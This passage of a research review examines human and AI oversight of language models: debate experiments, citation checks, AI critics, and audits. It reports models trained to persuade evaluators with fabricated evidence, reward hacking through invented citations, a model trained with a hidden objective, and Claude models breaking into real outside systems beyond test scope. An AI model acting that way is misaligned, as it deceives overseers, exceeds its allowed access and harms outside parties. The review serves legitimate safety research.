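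For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes and saw a question, two possible answers, the model's argument and the whole passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
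| Reading, imitated chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, it also misled people far less often on the questions it got wrong.

These percentages measure wrong answers, not how often evaluators accepted fabricated evidence. Wen and colleagues read the arguments and found that the model invented support both before and after training, but the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and more convincing afterwards. In one case the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was correct. The trained model also quoted selectively, contradicted itself less and hid its fallacies better. The researchers did not count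 these tactics, so it is unknown how much of the 24-point rise came from fabrication.

The evaluators could consult the passage but had little time to do so. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or under 4,000 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The result therefore applies to hurried judges who could have checked more with more time.

The programmers could produce their own evidence by writing tests, but this did not protect them from error. They wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs than for the untrained model's, and still made more mistakes in judging them. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a programmer's three to five tests while failing many of the official ones. They were also harder to read, which made the programmers rely even more on tests.

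Later work has not settled the cause of this pattern, though Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, described earlier, found a similar one with an AI judge. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether training of this general kind makes models invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what that measure is supposed to track. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses in advance and compared twelve open models at successive stages of training. On questions whose answers appear in real but rarely cited works, an estimated 4.8% of the untuned models' answers contained a fabricated citation, compared with 56.7% of the finished models' answers.

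Most of that rise came at the first stage, when models learn to imitate example answers, rather than at the later stages, which use preferences or rewards. The untuned models also seldom cited anything, which kept their fabrication rate low. So reward may contribute to invented citations, but learning to follow instructions could alone explain the same results. Naboulsi concludes that the case for reward hacking is unproven.

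### Advisers that are usually right

Real advisers are usually right, unlike the consultants in most experiments, so people are tempted to defer to them. To study this, Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4's own answers to 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The answers were right 75% of the time. Each of 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching the answer online.

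Participants' research made them no more accurate than if they had agreed with the AI every time, which would have scored 75%. They were right 74% of the time when they started with only the AI's answer, and 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to research. They leaned more towards the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

Their average confidence in wrong answers also rose after the research. In a single case, that can be reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction 30% of the time when the AI is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. A person who starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the AI's answer should move to about 4 to 1 after finding no contradiction, and to 2 to 1 against after finding one. Most people researching a wrong answer should therefore become slightly more confident, but the 30% who find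 a contradiction should become much less confident. On the study's log-odds scale, average confidence in wrong answers should then fall rather than rise.

The most likely explanation is that participants treated a fruitless search as stronger confirmation than it was. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was right. However, GPT-4 got only twelve of the questions wrong, and online material about those twelve may have been unusually misleading.

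In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested a simple remedy, which was to have people read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Half of the 192 participants read the arguments. They followed the AI's answer less and did better when the AI was wrong, though that finding was exploratory. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the difference was not reliable, and accuracy was again no better than the AI's 75%. Those who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the AI was usually right and they doubted it more.

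In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer although the AI's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that stays consistent, and Wen and colleagues' training made arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

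These results also cast doubt on an encouraging 2022 experiment, in which people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Participants may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the AI knows everything the person does. They may also have sent more messages before wrong answers simply because those questions were harder.

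### AI critics and invented bugs

A critic could give an overseer some of the help that an opposing debater gives a judge. OpenAI's 2024 code critic, described earlier, sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. When McAleese and colleagues made it more thorough, it invented more problems. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. People can therefore filter out some invented bugs when they can look at the line of code in question.

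How likely a bug report is to be right depends partly on how often the code is faulty. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of faulty programs and 30% of sound ones. If half the programs are faulty, 73% of the programs it criticises are faulty. If only one program in ten is faulty, the figure for the same critic drops to 23%. As AI systems write better code, a growing share of the bug reports will be false alarms, and reviewers may start to ignore the genuine ones.

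Unlike OpenAI's critic, Kenton and colleagues' critic had a reason to win the argument, and its long critiques persuaded the AI judge to reject even correct solutions. A human reviewer might lose patience with them, or might be persuaded as the AI judge was.

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 offered a gentler form of critique by suggesting six questions that a person could research to check its answer. For the twelve answers it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first wave of participants, people with the suggestions did slightly worse than people without them. This difference disappeared in a second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and paid a bonus for correct answers.

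One participant checked each suggested point, found that it matched the AI's answer, and took this as a sign that the answer was right. If the same model writes both the answer and the list of points to check, the list may leave out what the model misunderstood.

### References that nobody opens

A citation looks like evidence that anyone can check, so it may persuade people who never check it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI summaries to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Participants trusted the same text less when they believed that AI had written it. Adding references raised their trust in the AI answers just as much when the references were invented, broken or otherwise invalid as when they were valid.

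Participants were wrong to trust an answer more because of an invalid reference, which gave it no support, though the answer itself could still be true. Their trust also rose when the page reported that 65% to 95% of users had found the answer helpful, and fell when it reported 5% to 35%, even though the researchers had picked these figures at random. Judges in a debate might respond in the same way to a verification mark, even if the check behind it was poor.

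By contrast, trust fell when Li and Aral coloured parts of the text to show how confident the AI was. This happened whether the confidence was high or low, perhaps because any signal of confidence reminds readers that the answer could be wrong.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded whether people checked the citations in a chatbot's answers. Their 303 participants each asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, and others got citations to pages picked at random from those found for other people's questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address.

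Readers hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. More than half of the readers never hovered over one. Hovering is a very weak check because it shows the address but not what the page contains.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which is odd because readers could tell the two apart only by hovering over the citations. The difference must have come from the few who checked, or from chance differences between the groups. When comparing different numbers of citations, the researchers also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes the results of that comparison look more certain than they are.

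Ding and colleagues state that even random citations raised trust. But their direct test covered only answers that someone had checked, and it found no difference in trust between answers with random citations (7.55) and answers without citations (7.73). This suggests checking can cancel the trust that an irrelevant citation adds. People who checked also trusted answers less in general, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

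### How often citation checks are wrong

If readers won't check citations, software could do it for them, and there are many fabricated ones to catch. In Naboulsi's experiment, an estimated 34% of the trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation when the question did not mention sources. The figure rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. It was 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise. These were open models that are now fairly old, and current systems that search the web may well do better. But an overseer who demands sources should expect some of the extra ones to be invented.

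To count the fabrications, Naboulsi first looked up each citation in five databases of research papers and court decisions. An AI judge with web access then examined those the databases had not confirmed. On a sample of 50 citations checked by hand, the database lookup alone was right 46% of the time, and the two steps together 96%. The 96% is less impressive given that 88% of the citations in the sample were real, so calling every citation real would have been right 88% of the time.

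On a harder sample of 150 citations, with many more fabrications, the combined check's accuracy fell to 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for labeling every citation real. The check caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Where fabrication is rarer than in this sample, a larger share of the flagged citations would be real.

| Verdict of the automatic check | Correct according to the hand check |
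|---|---|
| Databases confirm the citation | 12 of 20 |
| Databases do not confirm it, AI judge calls it real | 43 of 45 |
| AI judge calls it fabricated | 48 of 60 |

Database confirmations were the least reliable verdicts, perhaps because a search can match an invented reference to a similar real one. The sample was only twenty citations, but the result was worrying enough that the AI judge rechecked 6,852 citations that the databases had confirmed. Naboulsi alone supplied the hand labels, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed.

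The AI judge also became stricter partway through the work. The share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had not changed. For questions about well-known works, the share it called real fell from 66% to 55%. At the same time, it began doing less research on each citation, and its verdicts stayed strict even after the amount of research recovered. In a human judge, this would count as a shift in response bias, and an overseer who saw only the marks would have no sign that it had happened.

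Among more than 40,000 citations, the check recorded no case of a real work cited for a claim it does not contain. It is hard to believe that this never happened, so the method probably couldn't detect it. A mark from such a check would show at most that the cited work exists. The marks in the debate experiments were much more dependable, because a program only had to find the exact words in one known story.

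### AI judges and polished fabrications

AI judges will often have to assess evidence as well as citations. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested seven language models on 4,800 false claims, each supported by fabricated evidence. One AI agent drafted the evidence, a second pointed out anything that clashed with well-known facts, and a third rewrote it. The models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

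For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with evidence that had gone through three rounds of rewriting. With fabricated evidence from an earlier method that didn't include rewriting, the average was 1.72, slightly lower than with no evidence. Across all the models, the rewritten evidence raised ratings by an average of 93%, though a percentage exaggerates the change on a scale that starts at 1.

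Human experts also found 89.5% of the polished evidence credible, so people would probably be vulnerable to it too. Some increase in belief is reasonable if a judge can't look anything up and the evidence resembles honest reporting. Because all the evidence was fabricated, the models' ratings show how readily they accepted it, but not how well they would tell it from genuine evidence.

Wan and colleagues suggest having another model consider whether someone intended the evidence to deceive, and warn the judge if so. This reduced the effect of the fabrications. It may be less useful in a debate, where an honest debater has as much reason as a dishonest one to try to persuade the judge with a striking quotation.

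## Human auditors and the records they examine

An auditor of an AI system usually has far more genuine evidence than a debate judge, but less help finding the part that matters. Debaters pick quotations and have a reason to attack each other's. In an audit, there may be no opponent, and the auditor chooses which records to open, most of which are genuine. If the captain's case were an audit, the judge would have the whole story and thousands of others, with no time to read them all. An auditor can still make the errors of false acceptance and wrongful discounting, but can also fail to open the important record, or read it without noticing anything significant.

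### Kinds of evidence and how to check their origin

| Evidence | Who or what produces it | How to check its origin | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Software that runs the model | Compare them with copies that another party kept | Whether any are missing |
| Action logs | The computers the system used, or the system itself | Compare them with logs from computers the system could not alter | Why the system acted |
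| Test results | The developer or an outside tester | Run the test again | Whether the test resembles real use |
| The system's own explanations | The system | Find them in the transcript | Whether they are true |
| Readings of the system's internals | Tools applied to the model | Repeat the reading on the same model | Whether the reading means what it seems to |
| The developer's report | The developer | Compare it with the underlying data | What the developer left out |

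Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, overlooked some transcripts when it searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The overlooked transcripts came from tests that also had internet access, and they contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed them only while assembling material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

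Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing Claude's transcripts, so the reviewer may share blind spots with the system under review.

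Incidents can be much more common in a particular test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, deliberately leaving the internet connected. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings before Anthropic did, so outsiders didn't have to rely on the developer for the basic facts.

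Investigators of such incidents often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now does much of this forensic work. The team has struggled to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in its working monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

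An auditor could treat a reading of this kind like a laboratory result with an unknown false positive rate, which limits the value of even the most explicit description as evidence. A clear English sentence may seem like stronger evidence than it is, as satisfying explanations did to mock jurors.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether human teams could work out what was wrong with a model. The researchers first taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things the training had never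 rewarded.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams' evidence included the model's behaviour, its internal activity and the results of searching its training data.

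One odd habit, such as an unexplained taste for chocolate, is weak evidence of a model's objective, but several habits with one plausible cause are much stronger evidence. If each of five habits were three times as probable in a model with this objective as in one without it, and the habits were otherwise independent, together they would have a likelihood ratio of 243. The training data could give a team more direct evidence, because it included documents the researchers had written to teach the model about the supposed errors. Developers in a real audit may have no such documents to hand over.

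The comparison between kinds of access is only suggestive, since only one team had limited access and it may have been weaker or unlucky. The exercise also included no model without a hidden objective, so it can't show how often the teams would have wrongly concluded that a model had one, and a team that suspected every model would have had an advantage. The researchers didn't plant forged records either. The teams had to interpret genuine evidence, which is probably a more common problem in an audit than detecting forgeries.

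Anthropic has since tested whether its audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). Open sabotage should be easier to recognise than an objective that leads a model to add chocolate to a recipe.

### What outside reviewers learn from withheld evidence

Outside reviewers often start from the developer's own report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which added a small piece of fabricated evidence, even if by mistake.

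METR judged the report's conclusion separately from its argument, agreeing with the conclusion but calling the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is some evidence because many people outside Anthropic were using the model and could have reported such automation.

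In a later case, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring without believing anything false.

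The reviewers could reasonably give the examples a lot of weight, because a developer has little reason to invent evidence of its own weaknesses. Schum and Martin made the same point about damaging testimony from a defendant's friend. But the review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal report, so Anthropic had chosen everything the reviewers saw. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing.

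Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. That last doubt makes a reassuring result much weaker evidence. If a method gives a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, that result has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

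More access does not always give auditors a clearer answer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive private data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could describe the kind of evidence that was redacted, but the public can't check how well it supports METR's conclusions.

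A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Financial auditors and the cost of suspicion

Under International Standards on Auditing, financial auditors may accept a client's records and documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, and they need not be experts in authentication. If something suggests that a document is forged or altered, they must investigate.

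This default makes sense only while forgeries stay rare and auditors act on the warning signs they notice. If one receipt in 10,000 were forged, an auditor with the same error rates as Tan and colleagues' participants would reject about 7,200 genuine receipts for each forgery caught. Auditors do better to question only records with a specific warning sign.

Auditors' employers may discourage them from investigating inconsistencies. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel and colleagues asked audit supervisors to evaluate a staff member who had investigated one. The versions of the case differed only in what the investigation found. Supervisors gave lower ratings when it found no misstatement, even though the suspicion had been appropriate.

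Consulting the supervisor during the work improved the ratings but did not effectively remove the penalty. The penalty appeared even when the evaluators had approved the extra work, according to a summary by IFAC, the international accountancy federation. Auditors in the field also expected their superiors to judge them this way.

If one in 20 justified investigations finds a real problem, supervisors who judge by results will penalize the auditor for the other 19. The auditor can avoid this by accepting the client's explanation sooner, but is then more likely to miss a real problem. A person auditing an AI could face the same penalty for stopping a product launch over a strange log entry that turns out to be harmless, although Brazel and colleagues studied only financial audits.

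Supervisors who reward good questions, whatever those questions uncover, appear to develop staff who are more likely to detect and report signs of fraud, according to NC State, Brazel's university. The rewards seem to work when supervisors give them consistently, but occasional rewards can backfire because an auditor may treat one as a lucky gain and then avoid further risks.

### Why people miss rare problems

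Even a well-motivated auditor may miss a problem because such problems are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and most of the evidence comes from studies of people searching images. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

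Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for hazards. People can also miss a rare kind of target when other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An auditor who often finds minor rule-breaking could likewise overlook a rarer and more serious kind.

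*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) challenged the effect. Fleck and Mitroff also found many misses when targets were rare, but people were answering "no" very quickly and often realised their mistake. Letting people correct their previous answer prevented most of the misses. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe offered the same option in a more realistic baggage search, and people still missed many rare targets, so hasty keypresses explain only some of the effect.

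Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of images. Mind wandering seems more relevant than hasty keypresses to an auditor who has been reading logs for several hours, though reading logs is a different task from searching pictures.

Part of the effect is a change in response bias, which is appropriate for someone who only wants to make few mistakes. A searcher with a *d′* of 2 makes the fewest errors by missing about 16% of targets when half the items contain one, and about 90% when only one in a hundred does, because a lower threshold would then cause too many false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the searcher should miss only about 16% even when targets are that rare. Telling auditors to be accurate could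 therefore be the wrong instruction when a missed problem would be disastrous.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tried seven changes to the task, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only one change, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

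### Inserting known test items into routine work

Airports already add fake threats to routine baggage screening. Their software can project a picture of a gun or knife onto the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then reveal the test after the screener responds. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get immediate feedback, and managers can estimate how many threats each screener misses.

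Some forensic laboratories use whole mock cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) describes how quality division staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center prepare samples with known answers and submit them as ordinary casework. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Analysts may take more care than usual when they know about a test, so hidden samples should give a better picture of everyday work.

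Planted records also let an organisation estimate how many real problems remain. Suppose auditors find 14 of 20 planted records and seven real problems. If the real problems are as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about ten, so about three remain. The estimate is rough, because finding 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. It will also be too low if real problems are subtler than the planted ones, which is likely when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

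Planting problems shows how often auditors miss them, but not how often auditors wrongly reject genuine records. To measure that, the organisation would also have to plant genuine records that look odd, such as a log with a harmless gap, and count how many the auditors reject. It would need a reliable list of everything it had planted to keep invented records out of the final report.

Inserting test items may not be the best use of an auditor's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners detected no more when known targets were added to the task than when two people screened every image. A second auditor can also catch the first one's false alarms if the two reach their findings separately.

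## Which experiments could be borrowed to test AI oversight

Researchers could measure false acceptance and wrongful discounting directly by putting an invented line into some debates and a genuine one into others, then asking judges what they believe about both the line and the answer. Mock-jury and forensic experiments supply most of the methods. The original debate proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), modelled judges as limited but free of error, and called for tests with real people as soon as possible.

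### A debate with one key line

The judge reads a debate about a story without seeing the story. One debater quotes a key line, such as the one about the gauge, and the researchers vary four things:

- The line is authentic or fabricated.
- It supports the correct answer or the wrong one.
- The opponent leaves it unchallenged, challenges it truthfully or challenges it falsely.
- The judge sees a verification mark or does not.

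Together these make 24 combinations. Another group should read the debate without the key line, to check whether the line has any effect, since the inadmissible evidence in the second study by Sandberg and colleagues had almost none.

Some of the fabricated lines have to support the correct answer. If they all supported the wrong one, researchers couldn't tell whether a judge had recognised a fabricated line or had just guessed the answer from the rest of the debate. A judge who believes a fabricated line supporting the correct answer gives the right verdict, so an experiment that scores only verdicts would count that mistake as a success.

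### Combinations that are impossible or misleading

The obvious challenge, "That line is not in the story," is always true of a fabricated line and always false of an authentic one, so two of the six pairings need a different kind of challenge.

| Key line | Truthful challenge | False challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Must concern something else, such as the next sentence | "That line is not in the story" |
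| Fabricated | "That line is not in the story" | Must concern something else, such as an invented next sentence |

The simplest solution is to use only accusations of fabrication. This removes eight of the 24 combinations, and the other 16 form a complete design in which the opponent either calls the line fabricated or doesn't. Challenges about context would fit better in a separate experiment on selective evidence.

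The researchers also have to decide where the lines come from. They could write two versions of each story, one with the line and one without it. Judges would then read the same debate whether the line was authentic or fabricated, so differences in wording couldn't affect the results. But judges couldn't tell the two apart without a mark, so this method can show how much an accusation or a mark changes the weight judges give a line, but not whether they can recognise a fabricated one. To test that, an AI debater has to invent some lines and pick others from real stories. A separate group should rate how strongly each line would support the answer if it were genuine, so the researchers can compare lines of similar strength.

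A perfectly balanced design, in which the opponent accuses half of the fabricated lines and half of the authentic ones, could teach judges who get feedback to ignore accusations. That would be sensible in the experiment, where an accusation is no evidence of fabrication, but a mistake outside it. Suppose that opponents in real debates accuse 90% of fabricated lines and 10% of authentic ones. A fabricated line is then nine times as likely to be accused as an authentic one, so judges should take accusations seriously. It is probably better to keep accusations in the experiment mostly accurate and accept that some groups will be smaller than others.

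Michael and colleagues suggest that as debaters improve and judges learn how skilled they are, a judge may be able to treat the lack of a refutation as proof. An unchallenged line should therefore seem more credible if the opponent has read the story and had room to object, and judges need to know whether both were true.

The mark also needs an exact definition. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a program that accepts a quotation only if it appears as one unbroken passage in the cited text, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. The quotation must have at least two words and eight characters. An AI model separately judges whether the quotations support the claim in context. The core experiment should base the mark only on the program's check, because a mark that also showed the quotation supports the claim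 would change how much weight judges give it in two ways at once.

If the program never makes mistakes, it can't mark a fabricated line "found". To learn how people respond to a faulty check, the researchers could add a group that sees some wrong marks and knows how often they occur. Telling judges that the marks are perfect and then showing them wrong ones would only measure whether people believe the experimenter.

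Finally, each side should speak first equally often for every story. In the detective debates run by Liu and colleagues, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories and fixed the speaking order within each one, so that side may have had an easier case in the two stories where it spoke first.

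### What judges know and what they rate

Every judge should know that debaters may invent lines and falsely accuse each other, roughly how often they invent lines, and what a mark means. Judges should not know which line the experiment is about. Liu and colleagues' procedure would suit this experiment well. Their participants did a practice round with feedback, then read the speeches in order, with a minimum time for each. They could give a verdict only after the last speech, and they earned a small bonus for the right answer.

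Judges rate the probability of each answer before the key line, after it, and after the opponent replies. If the opponent doesn't challenge the line, its reply should be about another point and as long as a challenge would be. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether judges changed their ratings because of the accusation or because they heard from the opponent again.

These ratings show how much the line moved the judge, but not why. Suppose a judge starts at 50% for the air supply and moves to 70% after reading about the gauge. The judge may have half believed a strong line or fully believed a weak one. Three more questions separate these possibilities:

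- How likely is it that the line is in the story?
- How likely is the answer if the line is definitely in the story?
- How likely is the answer if the debater definitely invented it?

Suppose the judge gives a 60% chance that the line is genuine, and puts the air supply at 90% if it is and 40% if it isn't. An overall rating of 70% for the air supply is then consistent, because 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. This judge thinks a genuine line would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but isn't sure the line is genuine. A judge who gives the same three answers but puts the air supply at 85% overall is relying on the line more than their doubts about it justify.

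If the line is authentic, the separate measures also show what kind of help a judge needs. A verification mark should help a judge who thinks the line has only a 60% chance of being genuine. It would do little for a judge who is already 95% sure the line is genuine but still moves only from 50% to 55%, because that judge underestimates what the line proves.

The answer scale should allow for very strong evidence. Khan and colleagues' judges gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, so a judge who started at 50% could not have shown an effective likelihood ratio above 19. Asking about authenticity early may make judges suspicious, but after the verdict they may adjust their answers to fit it. Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only afterwards. It would be better to ask half the judges early and half late, and to include several other lines so that the key one doesn't stand out. Some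 judges should give only a verdict, to check whether giving ratings changes how people decide.

### Methods for debate, critique and audit

Each of the methods in this table answers a different question, and none would be enough alone.

| Borrowed method | Question about oversight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmarks | Do judges give a line the weight it deserves, given the risk of fabrication? | The benchmark depends on assumed probabilities, and the answer scale affects the result |
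| Signal detection | Does a warning, mark or training course improve discrimination or only add suspicion? | It needs many items, and the researchers must know which are authentic |
| Later discrediting | How much influence does an exposed fabrication keep, and does doubt spread to genuine lines? | Repeated questions may prompt judges to correct themselves |
| Deliberating panels | Does discussion spread a sound objection or a convincing fabrication? | Members influence each other, so many panels are necessary |
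| Seeded test items | How often do working auditors miss forged records or reject genuine ones? | Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones |
| Varied fabrication rates | Do judges adjust their trust when fabrication becomes rarer or more common? | Low rates require very large samples |

Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a different statement on the same topic after the debate, to see whether the debate had changed their wider beliefs. To test the effects of later discrediting, researchers could similarly tell judges that the line about the gauge is fake, then ask whether the captain was a careful planner. A judge may stop believing the line but keep a conclusion drawn from it.

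Experiments with panels require many participants. *Diverging Decisions?*, a study of mock juries, recruited 300 people in 58 juries but could use only 220 people in 49. The researchers dropped two juries for disruptive behaviour such as sleeping or refusing to deliberate. They also excluded 37 people who failed a question checking whether they had noticed the plaintiff's ethnicity, 26 from one version of the case and 11 from the other. Uneven exclusions like these can undo the benefit of random assignment. A debate experiment should therefore keep judges who overlooked the verification mark, because the mark's effect in practice depends partly on whether judges notice it.

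Giving panel members different information would also help. The researchers could privately tell one member that the key line is missing from the story and see whether the others listen. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of one AI model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer somewhat more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). In panels of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often, though neither difference was clearly reliable with only three judges.

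In a test of critique, the evidence judges weigh is an alleged flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a suitable setup, in which an AI judge sees a problem and a proposed answer, with or without a critic's argument. Researchers could adapt it for human judges by attaching a real or invented bug report to a faulty program, and an invented one to a sound program. A judge who believes an invented report about a faulty program is right to reject the program, but does so for a bad reason. Researchers should therefore record both the judge's verdict on the program and whether the judge believed the report.

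Researchers also need a rule for reports that are partly right. In classifying citations, Naboulsi counted a real work with the wrong year as real, but counted a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. Under a comparable rule, a bug report might count as authentic if it describes a real fault but gives the wrong line number. The researchers should settle the rule before they see the judges' answers.

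An audit experiment could give auditors several thousand genuine records from a test system, including some that look odd, along with a few forged ones. The software would record which files each auditor opened, and the auditors would rate the authenticity and importance of each file they used. Researchers could then tell whether an auditor never opened a forged log, opened it and believed it, or recognised the forgery but ignored what it revealed about whoever made it.

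Any test meant to show that an oversight protocol is worth using also needs a demanding comparison, in which judges consult an AI adviser that argues for its own answer rather than an assigned one. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol had helped human judges more than this kind of consultation with a leading model.

### How many judges are needed

Suppose researchers want to know whether verification marks raise judges' accuracy from 70% to 80%. They show the marks to one group of judges but not to another. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 293 independent judgments in each group.

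Twenty judgments from one person are not independent, because some people are more careful or more trusting than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.05, researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many judgments as they would if all were independent. That is about 571 per arm, or 29 people giving 20 each. With a correlation of 0.10, they would need 43 people. At 0.05, one person's judgments can never be worth more than 20 independent ones, however many debates they read. Each of Khan and colleagues' judges, who had 47 questions, would provide the equivalent of about 14.

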